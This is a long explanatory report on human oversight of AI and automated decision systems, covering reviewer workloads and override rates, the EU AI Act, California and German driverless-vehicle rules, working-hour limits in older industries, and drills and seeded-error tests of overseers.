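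In 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, he wrote, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. His account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers, who also said the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria.

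Outsiders need records of individual reviews to settle these disputes. An average review time can combine careful decisions with thousands of bulk approvals, and it may leave out time an official spent examining the evidence before the recorded review began. An organisation that says its reviews are thorough could publish the distribution of review times and the share of decisions that independent experts would have made differently. If it starts timing only when a reviewer opens the approval screen, it should also record any earlier checks.

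### What reviewers do when they are free to disagree

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI if they could reject any of its recommendations. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

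About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals whether their AI could lead them to discriminate. The applicants were real people who had earlier solved sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

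Participants were as likely to follow the AI that discriminated as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent that discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Italian and German participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some participants overrode the fair AI in line with such preferences. Giving overseers more freedom can therefore add unfairness as well as remove it.

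The payment scheme may have contributed to this result. The generic model predicted applicants' performance more accurately in the researchers' checks (about 92% versus 85%), so participants had a financial reason to follow it. Employers often create similar incentives, but the experiment doesn't show what the same people would do if their employer rewarded fairness.

The study's finding about loyalty to employers rests on less evidence than its sample size suggests, because it comes from interviews and workshops for which 13 of the professionals volunteered. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible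 biases. For the benefits office, the guidance means writing down what justifies rejecting the algorithm's result, such as income assigned to the wrong months, and stating that saving money does not justify approving it.

### Interpreting a low override rate

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure does not show whether the system is usually right or officers simply defer to it.

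The table shows two imaginary offices with the same override rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per day | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Overrides | 26 (1%) | 26 (1%) |
| Overrides that were correct | 23 | 23 |
| Wrong proposals in total | 26 | 208 |
| Share of wrong proposals caught | 88% | 11% |

The two offices differ in their approved cases. Checking every override would not distinguish them, since 23 of the 26 were correct in both. If experts re-examine 300 of the approved cases without seeing the original decision, they should expect to find about 22 errors in office B and probably none in office A. At twenty minutes per case, this takes 100 hours, or less than a day and a half of the 12 reviewers' time.

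Other records can help explain why reviewers don't override. If reviewers override similar proposals less often on busy days, lack of time is a likely cause, because a longer queue does not make the algorithm more accurate. Large differences in override rates between offices that use the same algorithm for similar claimants suggest that local managers influence reviewers' decisions. The office should also check whether staff change the input data and run the algorithm again, as they did in Poland. Successful appeals reveal some errors, but a small number of appeals is weak evidence of good decisions, because many people never appeal.

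An overall rate can also hide differences in how reviewers treat recommendations. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A mistake in an extreme score could therefore do more damage than one in a mid-range score, so the office should calculate override and error rates separately for each range.

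An accidental fault can serve the same purpose as the planted errors described earlier. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child welfare tool malfunctioned and showed call workers some incorrect risk scores. Researchers later compared these with the correct scores and found that the workers had appropriately overridden the tool in many of the affected cases. Staff in a public agency can therefore provide useful oversight, at least when they have other information about the family and are allowed to use it.

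Such comparisons are harder when people disagree about the right answer, most of all in judgements about fairness. By contrast, records can usually show whether a claimant earned the money in July or in November. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias influenced a decision.

### When overseers take the blame

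In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to a machine can be blamed for a failure they had limited control over. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators failed to notice that a valve had stuck open. An indicator light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was closed. Another example is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots in control. Elish argues that automation changes what people can see and practise, while responsibility stays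 with whoever is at the controls when the automation fails.

Overseers can still be at fault under this argument. The safety driver in the Tempe crash was watching a television show, though Uber's poor supervision also contributed to the crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's accidents are selected illustrations, so they can't show how often organisations shift blame this way, but they do show what an investigation can miss if it stops at the last person who could have intervened.

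Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight arrangements can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. If a reviewer in the larger benefits office approves a wrongful payment stop, an investigator should find out how many cases the reviewer had that day, what was on the screen, and what happened to colleagues who rejected similar proposals. Replacing the reviewer will not prevent the next error if the reviewer had 217 cases, the screen showed a summary without monthly wages, and a colleague had been reprimanded for rejecting a similar proposal.

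Blaming the reviewer also makes errors harder to find, because staff who expect punishment have less reason to report their own mistakes. A deployer can still discipline people for recklessness, such as approving files without opening them when they had time to read them, while treating honest mistakes as information about the system.

### Setting up the role

The office should begin by measuring a proper review. It can take 200 recent files of different types, hide the algorithm's proposals and time experienced caseworkers who have no daily target. Other experts then check the decisions. Repeating the exercise with limits of two, five and ten minutes on comparable files would show how quickly accuracy falls. The number of reviewers follows from

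reviewers = cases per day × measured minutes per case ÷ review minutes per person per day

This is a minimum because it leaves no slack for busy days or absences. Cover outside office hours requires more people, as in the earlier control room calculation.

An office that cannot afford 145 reviewers can have the algorithm make fewer proposals. With 12 reviewers spending twenty minutes on each review, the office can stop at most 216 payments a day. Other claims should continue unchanged until someone has time to review them, and the software should never treat an expired deadline as approval. If the office will not hire more reviewers or reduce the number of proposals, it should not count human review as a safeguard. Green (2022) would require agencies to justify any proposed human oversight with evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

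Reviewers also need a protected right to stop the system. A written rule should let any reviewer block a payment decision without advance permission, and suspend a whole category of proposals after seeing the same error several times. A manager may reverse either action, but only in writing, with a reason and their own name. The rule should protect reviewers from penalties for reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong, and give them someone outside their line of management to contact if a supervisor pressures them. The EDPS makes the general point that overseers can use their authority only if they do not fear "implicit or explicit" consequences from their employer.

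The office should ask for reasons for approvals as well as rejections. Otherwise, reviewers can still avoid paperwork by approving, as in Poland. A reviewer might select the document that settled the case and add one sentence, which takes perhaps 30 seconds. For 216 cases, that is 1.8 of the team's 72 hours, but for 2,600 cases it would be nearly 22 hours. Reviewers may start pasting in the same sentence every time, so someone should compare a sample of the reasons with the files. They should check a sample of overrides the same way, because reviewers can introduce their own errors and biases.

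Finally, the office should fund reviewers independently of its targets for cases closed or money saved. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban call for dedicated staff with the time and support to analyse and overturn AI decisions. If reviewers also process new claims, a manager with a growing backlog will move them to that work. Someone who isn't responsible for the backlog should therefore assess the reviewers' performance, based on how accurate their decisions are in checked samples. The office should also not set a minimum number of overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct proposals.

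## What the law requires on staffing, training, hours and communications

Most laws don't spell out measures as specific as giving reviewers twenty minutes per file and a protected right to stop a payment. Some laws set numbers, such as 30 seconds to answer an emergency call. More often, they use general words, such as "necessary" training, or make companies disclose their own figures. The EU relies mostly on general words, while California combines all three approaches. Rules that fix crew sizes and working hours are more common in older industries, where regulators usually adopted them after accidents.

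### The EU AI Act

The Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

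The only staffing number in Article 14 applies to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough colleagues, enough time per case and a working connection, but the article doesn't mention these. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk even when used as instructed.

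The Act can still produce a binding number indirectly, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions require twenty minutes per file, an office that allows two minutes would probably be in breach. The office could argue that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. A provider competing for customers also has little reason to include such an expensive condition.

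Article 4 applies to all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* softened this duty in July 2026, so organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. A general online course might satisfy the new Article 4, but it would not teach a caseworker to spot wages that an algorithm has assigned to the wrong months.

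#### When and where the articles apply

Only Article 4 applies so far. The 2026 regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial list of the changes, shows no change to the wording of Article 14 or 26.

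Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A benefits office could therefore buy an existing algorithm in 2028 without having to comply at first, although the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

The control room with 600 cars falls almost entirely outside these articles. Only a few parts of the Act apply directly to AI in road vehicles and aircraft, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The European Union plans to add requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 to the laws for those products. These would include the provider's duties under Article 14 but not the deployer's under Article 26. A robotaxi would then have to be easy to oversee, but any duty to train its overseers and give them authority would have to come from other laws.

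Labour law fills part of the gap on working hours. The EU's Working Time Directive limits the working week to 48 hours on average and requires 11 hours of rest in every 24, with some exceptions. These limits cover overseers as they do other employees. The directive also entitles workers to a rest break in any working day longer than six hours, but it does not otherwise restrict how long someone may watch a screen without a break.

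#### The draft standard on human oversight

A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* and took comments until 7 October. The first AI Act standard to gain official recognition, announced that same month, covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

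DIN's published contents list for the draft includes a "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict" and tests for automation bias. It has no heading for staffing levels, working hours or networks, though the clause on overload may touch on staffing. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. A benefits office that buys its algorithm may therefore find little in it about running its own team.

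The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have also adopted a temporary shortcut for AI standards. If the first round of consultation has a positive result, they can skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version. If they do so here, a proposal to add rules on fatigue would come too late for the first edition.

### The case for and against general wording

A law that covers hospitals, banks and benefits offices can hardly set one staffing ratio. Even for identical cars, the earlier calculation gave 30 cars per assistant in a small fleet and about 158 in a large one. A legal limit of 100 cars per assistant would force the large fleet to hire people it did not need and let the small one operate with too few assistants.

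But companies can easily satisfy general wording on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight under Article 26. A chart shows who has the job but not whether that person has time to do it. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but an inspector would first have to show that, for example, 1.7 minutes per case falls short of "necessary support".

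*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a law for all sectors has to be vague, but objects that Article 14 ignores known limits of human monitoring, such as automation bias. The final text does mention this bias, but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The training studies described earlier suggest that this is weak protection.

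Instead of setting a staffing number, a law could require each deployer to record how long a proper review takes, how many cases arrive and how many reviewers are on duty. An inspector could then work out how many reviewers the caseload needs and compare that with the roster. The deployer would have to explain any shortfall, rather than the inspector having to prove that one exists.

### California's rules for driverless vehicles

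California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 for testing vehicles without a driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* sets out what a company must do before it can begin these tests.

The rules are most precise about emergencies. A company must certify that it will answer a dedicated line for emergency services within 30 seconds whenever its vehicles are on public roads. Emergency workers beside a car must also be able to reach the company's staff within 30 seconds through the car's voice link. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, which the rules do not define but which should exclude an ordinary customer service agent. This requirement took effect for light vehicles on 1 July 2026, after the San Francisco blackout. When an emergency official tells a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, the company has two minutes to pass the instruction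 on to its fleet.

A company can calculate how many staff it needs to meet the 30-second limit. Suppose emergency services call six times an hour, about the rate during the blackout, and each call takes five minutes. By the Erlang C formula, two people who do nothing else would answer 91% of calls in time, three would answer 99% and four would answer 99.9%. The rule requires the company to "ensure" a prompt answer and does not allow any percentage of late ones, so the company needs some staff in reserve even for so few calls.

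The rules set no such limit for requests from the cars themselves, but a company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many remote assistants need to be available at a given time. The department can then examine the staffing calculation without imposing a ratio.

The rules take a similar approach to communications. Companies must disclose the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and the assistant, and explain how they tested that the vehicles operate safely with those delays. They must use a redundant network to monitor the vehicle and the link, and describe what happens when the link fails. The rules set no maximum latency or minimum availability, and they do not require the redundant network to have its own masts or power supply, so a company could comply with two networks that fail in the same blackout.

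#### Remote assistants and remote drivers

Remote assistants must pass training and assessments before they handle each type of request. They also need a valid driving licence. The text does not explicitly require an American licence, though companies must record where each licence was issued. Waymo's use of assistants with Philippine licences therefore appears compatible with this wording.

Remote drivers, who steer or brake a vehicle from elsewhere, face stricter requirements. They need a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record. The company must also describe how it assesses and reduces the risk of fatigue. If the vehicle weighs 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, remote drivers are subject to the same limits on working hours as ordinary truck drivers.

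These rules set no hours limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles or for remote assistants to vehicles of any weight. The section on assistants does not mention fatigue. Steering remotely leaves less room for error than giving advice, which is a reason to treat drivers more strictly. But an assistant can also misread a school bus signal at the end of a twelve-hour night shift, and a company could schedule such shifts without breaking these rules.

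Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle. The section on assistants gives them this technical power but does not protect them from managers who criticise them for using it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can now order a company that cannot support its fleet safely to run fewer vehicles, operate in a smaller area or for fewer hours, or put a person back in the car. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. When Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. A regulator may be quicker to order a partial cut than a complete ban or a national halt to new permits like China's.

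### Germany's rules

German law is more specific about qualifications and lost connections. A 2021 law requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can approve manoeuvres or switch off the automated driving. A 2022 ordinance under that law required supervisors to have a driving licence, training from the manufacturer, and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field. An engineer may be better at diagnosing a faulty sensor, but a degree does not show that someone can interpret a traffic scene quickly.

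The vehicle must have a "sufficiently stable" radio link to the supervisor and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the link breaks. A whole fleet could still stop at once if its vehicles lost contact together. The vehicle must also refuse any manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor that would endanger someone. The law does not define how stable the link has to be or how many vehicles one person may supervise.

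These rules cover vehicles that drive themselves. A separate ordinance has allowed people to steer vehicles from a remote control station since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial.

### Crews and working hours in older industries

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set minimum crews for reactors. Its 1983 rule required a plant with one running reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. A senior operator had to be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls.

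Limits on working hours took longer. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. At the time the NRC had only a policy on overtime, which plants applied inconsistently. Barry Quigley, a reactor operator, petitioned for enforceable limits in 1999, and the NRC adopted them in 2008. They allowed at most 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and normally required ten hours off between shifts. A presidential order in May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations, so these figures may no longer be current law.

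American airlines also had duty limits for decades before a crash prompted stricter ones. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots but could not determine how much it contributed. Congress then ordered new rules, which took effect in 2014. They limit a two-pilot passenger crew to eight or nine hours of flying within a duty period of 9 to 14 hours, which depends on the starting time and the number of flights. Pilots who start in the middle of the night get the shortest duty periods. Cargo airlines are exempt because the regulator judged that the costs would exceed the benefits.

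Federal rules have limited truck drivers' hours since the late 1930s, when regulators were concerned about exhausted drivers. They may now generally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after ten hours off duty. California applies these limits to remote drivers of heavy vehicles on interstate work.

#### How good the evidence is

Research on sleep and the body clock strongly supports some limit on working hours, but not a specific one. In 2003 Jeffrey Goode compared American airline accidents with pilots' schedules. Pilots who had been on duty for at least 13 hours accounted for 1% of duty time but 5% of the accidents involving human error. That suggests a much higher risk, but the 5% is only a handful of accidents. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether the 2008 limits prevented any.

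Trucking is a better test of enforcement. From December 2017, most American trucks had to have electronic logs, which made driving hours harder to falsify. In 2021 Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers broke the hours limits less often afterwards, but that accidents did not appear to fall. Drivers at small firms committed more offences such as speeding, perhaps to cover the same distance in the time allowed. A benefits office could likewise cause its reviewers to rush if it shortened their shifts but kept their daily targets.

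#### What carries over to AI

Limits on working hours carry over best to AI oversight, because people need the same amount of sleep whatever machine they oversee. A deployer should treat the older limits as the outer bounds. The nuclear rule's weekly cap would allow six twelve-hour shifts in seven days, which few careful employers would schedule for night work. Limiting hours also does not ensure that people pay attention. The safety driver in the Tempe crash was well within all of these limits.

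Minimum crew sizes are harder to copy from nuclear plants, where designs change slowly and crews follow written procedures and practise together in a simulator. Driving software may change every two weeks, and a change in benefit law can raise a caseworker's load overnight. Even the NRC accepts a different crew size when a company can justify it, and in 2021 it approved a plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 of NuScale's small reactors from one control room, based partly on simulator tests. A regulator could similarly require a robotaxi company to show that its staff can cope with a simulated blackout.

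Nuclear operators, pilots and ordinary truck drivers work on site or on board, so their rules offer little guidance on what to do when a remote connection fails. The rules are more useful as a model for authority. American aviation law makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and bars airlines from letting pilots fly if they report being too tired, but few people who oversee AI have comparable protection.

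The table shows where each set of rules gives a number, uses general wording or has no provision. The California column covers driverless testing, and the German column covers the 2021 law and its ordinance.

| Condition | EU AI Act | California | Germany | Older American industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough overseers | Two people to confirm a remote biometric match; otherwise "necessary support" | No ratio; company describes how it decides | No ratio | At least four licensed operators per shift for one running reactor (1983 rule) |
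| Training | "Necessary" competence and training | Assessment for each type of request; valid driving licence | Technical qualification, manufacturer's training and driving licence | Licences for reactor operators and pilots |
| Working hours | None in the Act; labour law sets general limits | Truck drivers' limits for remote drivers of heavy vehicles; none for assistants | None in these rules; labour law sets general limits | 72 hours a week in nuclear plants (2008 rule); 11 hours' driving for truckers |
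| Connection | No latency or availability figure | Redundant network; average and maximum latency disclosed | "Sufficiently stable" link; vehicle stops itself if it breaks | Little guidance, because staff are on site or on board |
| Time to respond or review | No figure | 30 seconds for emergency services; none for the cars' requests | Supervisor must act without delay | A licensed person always at the reactor's controls |
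| Authority to stop | "Necessary authority", and a way to override or stop the system | Remote staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle | Supervisor must switch off automated driving when necessary | Pilot in command has final authority |

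## Testing the arrangement and deciding what to do if it fails

Even if a rule says someone must be able to stop the system, that person may be unable to do it at 4 a.m. in a storm. California asks companies that want to run cars without a driver for some evidence. They must describe their remote assistance response times and how they test their plans for incidents. The California DMV gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples of such tests. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imagined emergency. They may discover that two people each expect the other to call the police, but they can't learn how long it takes to stop the system. To measure that, a deployer has to stage a harmless version of the emergency and time the stop.

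Four tests cover most of the intervention path. The pass marks below are for the control room with 600 cars and the benefits office with four caseworkers. They come mostly from the time budgets in the earlier examples.

| Test | Control room passes if | Benefits office passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced stop | The car stops within 90 seconds of the first signal | The payments system acts on the rejection before the payment date |
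| Loss of contact | Contact returns within 30 seconds, or the car gets out of the way by itself | Staff notice the missing proposals the same day, and payments continue |
| Surge of requests | Assistants pick up 99% of urgent requests within 50 seconds | No payment stops because a review is late |
| Seeded errors | Assistants correct at least a set share of the software's mistakes | Caseworkers reject at least a set share of wrong proposals in time |

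### Timing an unannounced stop

The tester picks a time at random from all the hours in the month, so that some drills fall at night or during a shift change. Only the shift supervisor knows about the drill, and the supervisor can cancel it if a real emergency begins. A test car with a safety driver on board sends the control room a recorded image of a flooded underpass, supposedly 90 seconds ahead, and a request for instructions on whether to continue. An assistant has to order the car to stop. If no order arrives in time, the safety driver ends the drill.

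The car and the console log the time of each step. The control room might allow 1 second for the signal, 30 for an assistant to become free, 5 to notice the water, 25 to decide, 1 for the command and 10 for the car to stop. That adds up to 72 seconds and leaves 18 to spare. A drill that takes 85 seconds passes, but if the car spent 60 of those seconds waiting for an assistant, the control room is close to having too few staff.

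In the benefits office, the tester creates a fictitious claimant whose payment the algorithm wrongly proposes to stop. The tester measures the time from when the proposal enters the queue until the payments system shows that the money will go out. If the tester stopped timing when the caseworker clicked "reject", the drill would not show that the payments department processes rejections only once a week.

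Hospitals have used drills like this. Mary Foote and colleagues reported in 2017 on 95 drills at 49 emergency departments in New York City, in which people arrived unannounced and pretended to have symptoms of measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection. Staff gave the visitor a mask and isolated them in 78% of the drills. The median time from arrival to isolation was 8.5 minutes, but the longest was 57 minutes, in which a real patient could have infected others in the waiting room.

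### Losing contact and overloading the queue

The link-cutting tests described earlier check the network. A drill for overseers also has to show what people do when contact fails. The tester cuts the main link to a test car without telling the assistants and records when someone notices, whether they switch to the second route and whether they know where the car will stop. The 30-second limit in the table is the time the car on the tram line had left for gaps in contact. In the benefits office, the tester can hold back one night's proposals and see whether anyone questions the empty queue.

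To test a surge, the control room replays recorded requests on a copy of its queue while another centre looks after the real cars. The tester raises the request rate tenfold, as in the blackout example, to 50 a minute. Six assistants together can answer nine a minute. If the control room wants no more than 60 cars standing still, someone has to start taking cars out of service within about a minute and a half. A supervisor who first has to phone a manager for permission will probably miss that deadline, which is a reason to use an automatic trigger.

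No realistic number of assistants could answer every request on time in such a surge, so the pass mark covers only urgent requests, like those from cars blocking a tram. The car on the tram line can wait for 50 of its 90 seconds, because deciding and driving clear take the other 40.

After testing the loss of contact and the surge separately, the deployer should test them together, because a blackout can cause both. A control room that passes each test may still fail when it has to handle twice the normal number of requests over a backup link without video.

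### Why the slowest 1% matters more than the mean

Suppose two control rooms both take 20 seconds on average to pick up a request. One always takes between 15 and 25 seconds. The other takes 10 seconds for 98 requests out of 100 and eight and a half minutes for the other two. A fleet of 600 cars that each make a request every two hours sends 7,200 requests a day, so in the second control room 144 requests a day wait eight and a half minutes. Harm occurs when a wait exceeds the time budget, and answering other cars quickly doesn't prevent it.

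The surge test shows the same problem. In the earlier triage example with six assistants, an urgent request waits 15 seconds on average, which looks comfortable against a limit of 50. Under the assumptions of the earlier queueing formulas, the share that waits longer than t seconds is

e^(−t ÷ mean wait) = e^(−50 ÷ 15) ≈ 3.6%

so about one urgent request in 28 comes too late, and the control room fails. A seventh assistant would bring the share down to about 1%.

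Drills alone can't measure the slowest 1% of responses well, because a deployer would need about 300 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing one such case. Ordinary request logs can fill much of the gap because they record thousands of waiting times a day. Drills can then cover the steps that rarely occur in normal work, such as a full stop.

### Planting errors among real cases

The benefits office can create seeded errors, the planted mistakes described earlier, by taking wrong proposals from its past records, changing the names and dates, and mixing 40 of them into the queue over four months. The payments system must recognise the fictitious claimants so that a missed error has no effect on anyone. After deciding each test case, the caseworker learns that it was a test and what was wrong with the proposal.

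Spreading the test over four months keeps errors rare. The office receives about 4,800 proposals in that time. If 1% of the real ones are wrong, adding 40 wrong ones raises the share of wrong proposals to 1.8%. Adding all 40 in one month would raise it to 4.2%, and caseworkers would probably catch a larger share of the errors than usual because people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

Suppose they catch 28 of the 40, or 70%. The uncertainty in this result follows from the Wilson interval. With p for the share caught, n for the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

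interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

This gives a range from about 55% to 82%. If the office required caseworkers to catch at least 80%, it could not be sure that they had failed. They would have to catch 37 of the 40 to show with the same confidence that they meet the standard.

Seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors get through, a method that the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed for software bugs in the 1970s. If caseworkers correctly rejected 35 real proposals in the same four months and they catch 70% of errors, there were about 50 wrong proposals (35 ÷ 0.7) and they missed about 15. The ends of the interval give a range of about 8 to 29 missed errors. This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they all come from mistakes that caseworkers caught in the past, they are probably easier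 to spot, which would make the true number of missed errors higher.

The control room can do the same with recorded scenes that the software has misread. These should include scenes where the software gave no alert, since people often overlook what a machine has not flagged.

### What a perfect record proves

A control room that passes 60 stop drills in a row may seem safe. But if the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of passing all 60 would be

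0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or almost one in twenty. By the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier, 60 drills without a failure therefore rule out, with about 95% confidence, only failure rates above 5%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 drills, and one failure in 60 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%.

The calculation also assumes that the drills represent the conditions in which overseers will have to act. Sixty drills on weekday mornings show little about how overseers would perform on a Sunday night. If the control room instead divides the 60 drills equally among mornings, evenings, nights and weekends, it has 15 of each, and a perfect record at night is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 20%. It should hold more drills in the conditions where it expects trouble, and report those results separately.

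Individual scores are even less certain. A caseworker who catches seven of ten seeded errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. A score this uncertain can justify a conversation or more practice, but not dismissing the caseworker.

### Costs, and staff who learn to spot tests

Airports have long experience with seeded errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require threat image projection, the method of inserting weapon images used in the airport trial described earlier, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. In the study, screeners rated a representative sample of these images and reported visible artefacts in 24% of them. A screener who learns to recognise the artefacts can score well without getting better at finding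 real bombs.

People also work more carefully when they know that a case is a test. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hugh Hansen and colleagues from the US Centers for Disease Control disguised test samples as patients' urine and sent them through clinics to the 13 laboratories those clinics used. Each laboratory missed between 11% and 94% of the samples containing barbiturates, and between 0% and 100% of those containing cocaine. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

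Tests that imitate the whole threat can find failures that picture tests miss. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case an alarm sounded, but the screener's pat-down failed to find a fake bomb taped to the investigator's back. Security would have passed a test that checked only whether the alarm sounded or whether a screener responded. But the investigators knew how screening worked, so the result does not show how often an ordinary smuggler would succeed.

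A deployer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real cases, having someone outside the team write them and retiring each one after use. It can also ask staff to mark any case they think is a test. If they mark most of the tests and few real cases, their test scores are weak evidence of how they handle real work.

Reviewing forty seeded files at twenty minutes each takes caseworkers about 13 hours, less than 1% of their reviewing time over the four months. Writing the files takes additional time. Stop drills are more expensive because they need a test car and a safety driver. Some staff will object to being deceived, so the deployer should tell them in advance that tests take place, though not when. Frequent drills with the same obvious alarm can also teach people to ignore it.

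### What is publicly known about failures

Outsiders can't calculate how often remote assistance fails, because the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would not disclose how often their assistants intervene. When his office published the companies' answers in March 2026, it asked the federal vehicle safety regulator to investigate and announced a bill that would include reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

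California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) now requires companies to report each time a car stands still for two minutes or more when it should be moving. When it revised its reports, CPUC noted that the earlier ones covered collisions and traffic citations but not these stops. Waymo cautions that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed outside help.

At a public conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo would not tell regulators how many of its cars had stalled in the San Francisco blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it volunteered a figure of 1,593 stops, but maintained that the same kind of data in its quarterly reports is confidential. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) was still reviewing Waymo's confidentiality claims for April to June when it updated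 its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* in August.

Platform Aeronaut, an independent index of these filings, lists only one row in each of Waymo's public files of stoppage incidents for the first three quarters of 2025. Calculating a stoppage rate requires both a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Waymo's monthly mileage is public (8.4 million miles in California in December 2025), but the incident count is missing. News reports of stalled cars give only a partial count and no mileage, so readers can't tell whether ten reported incidents reflect a dangerous service or a very large one.

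The wrong denominator can also mislead. For April to June 2026, Platform Aeronaut lists 935 stoppages and 50,433 trips for the robotaxi company Zoox's driverless cars, or about one stoppage for every 54 trips. For Zoox's cars with a person on board, it lists 671 stoppages and only 771 trips. Those cars probably covered many miles without making a passenger trip, so the 47-fold difference in stoppages per trip doesn't show that a car is 47 times as likely to get stuck with a person in it. Miles would be a better basis for comparison.

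#### California's immobilisation reports

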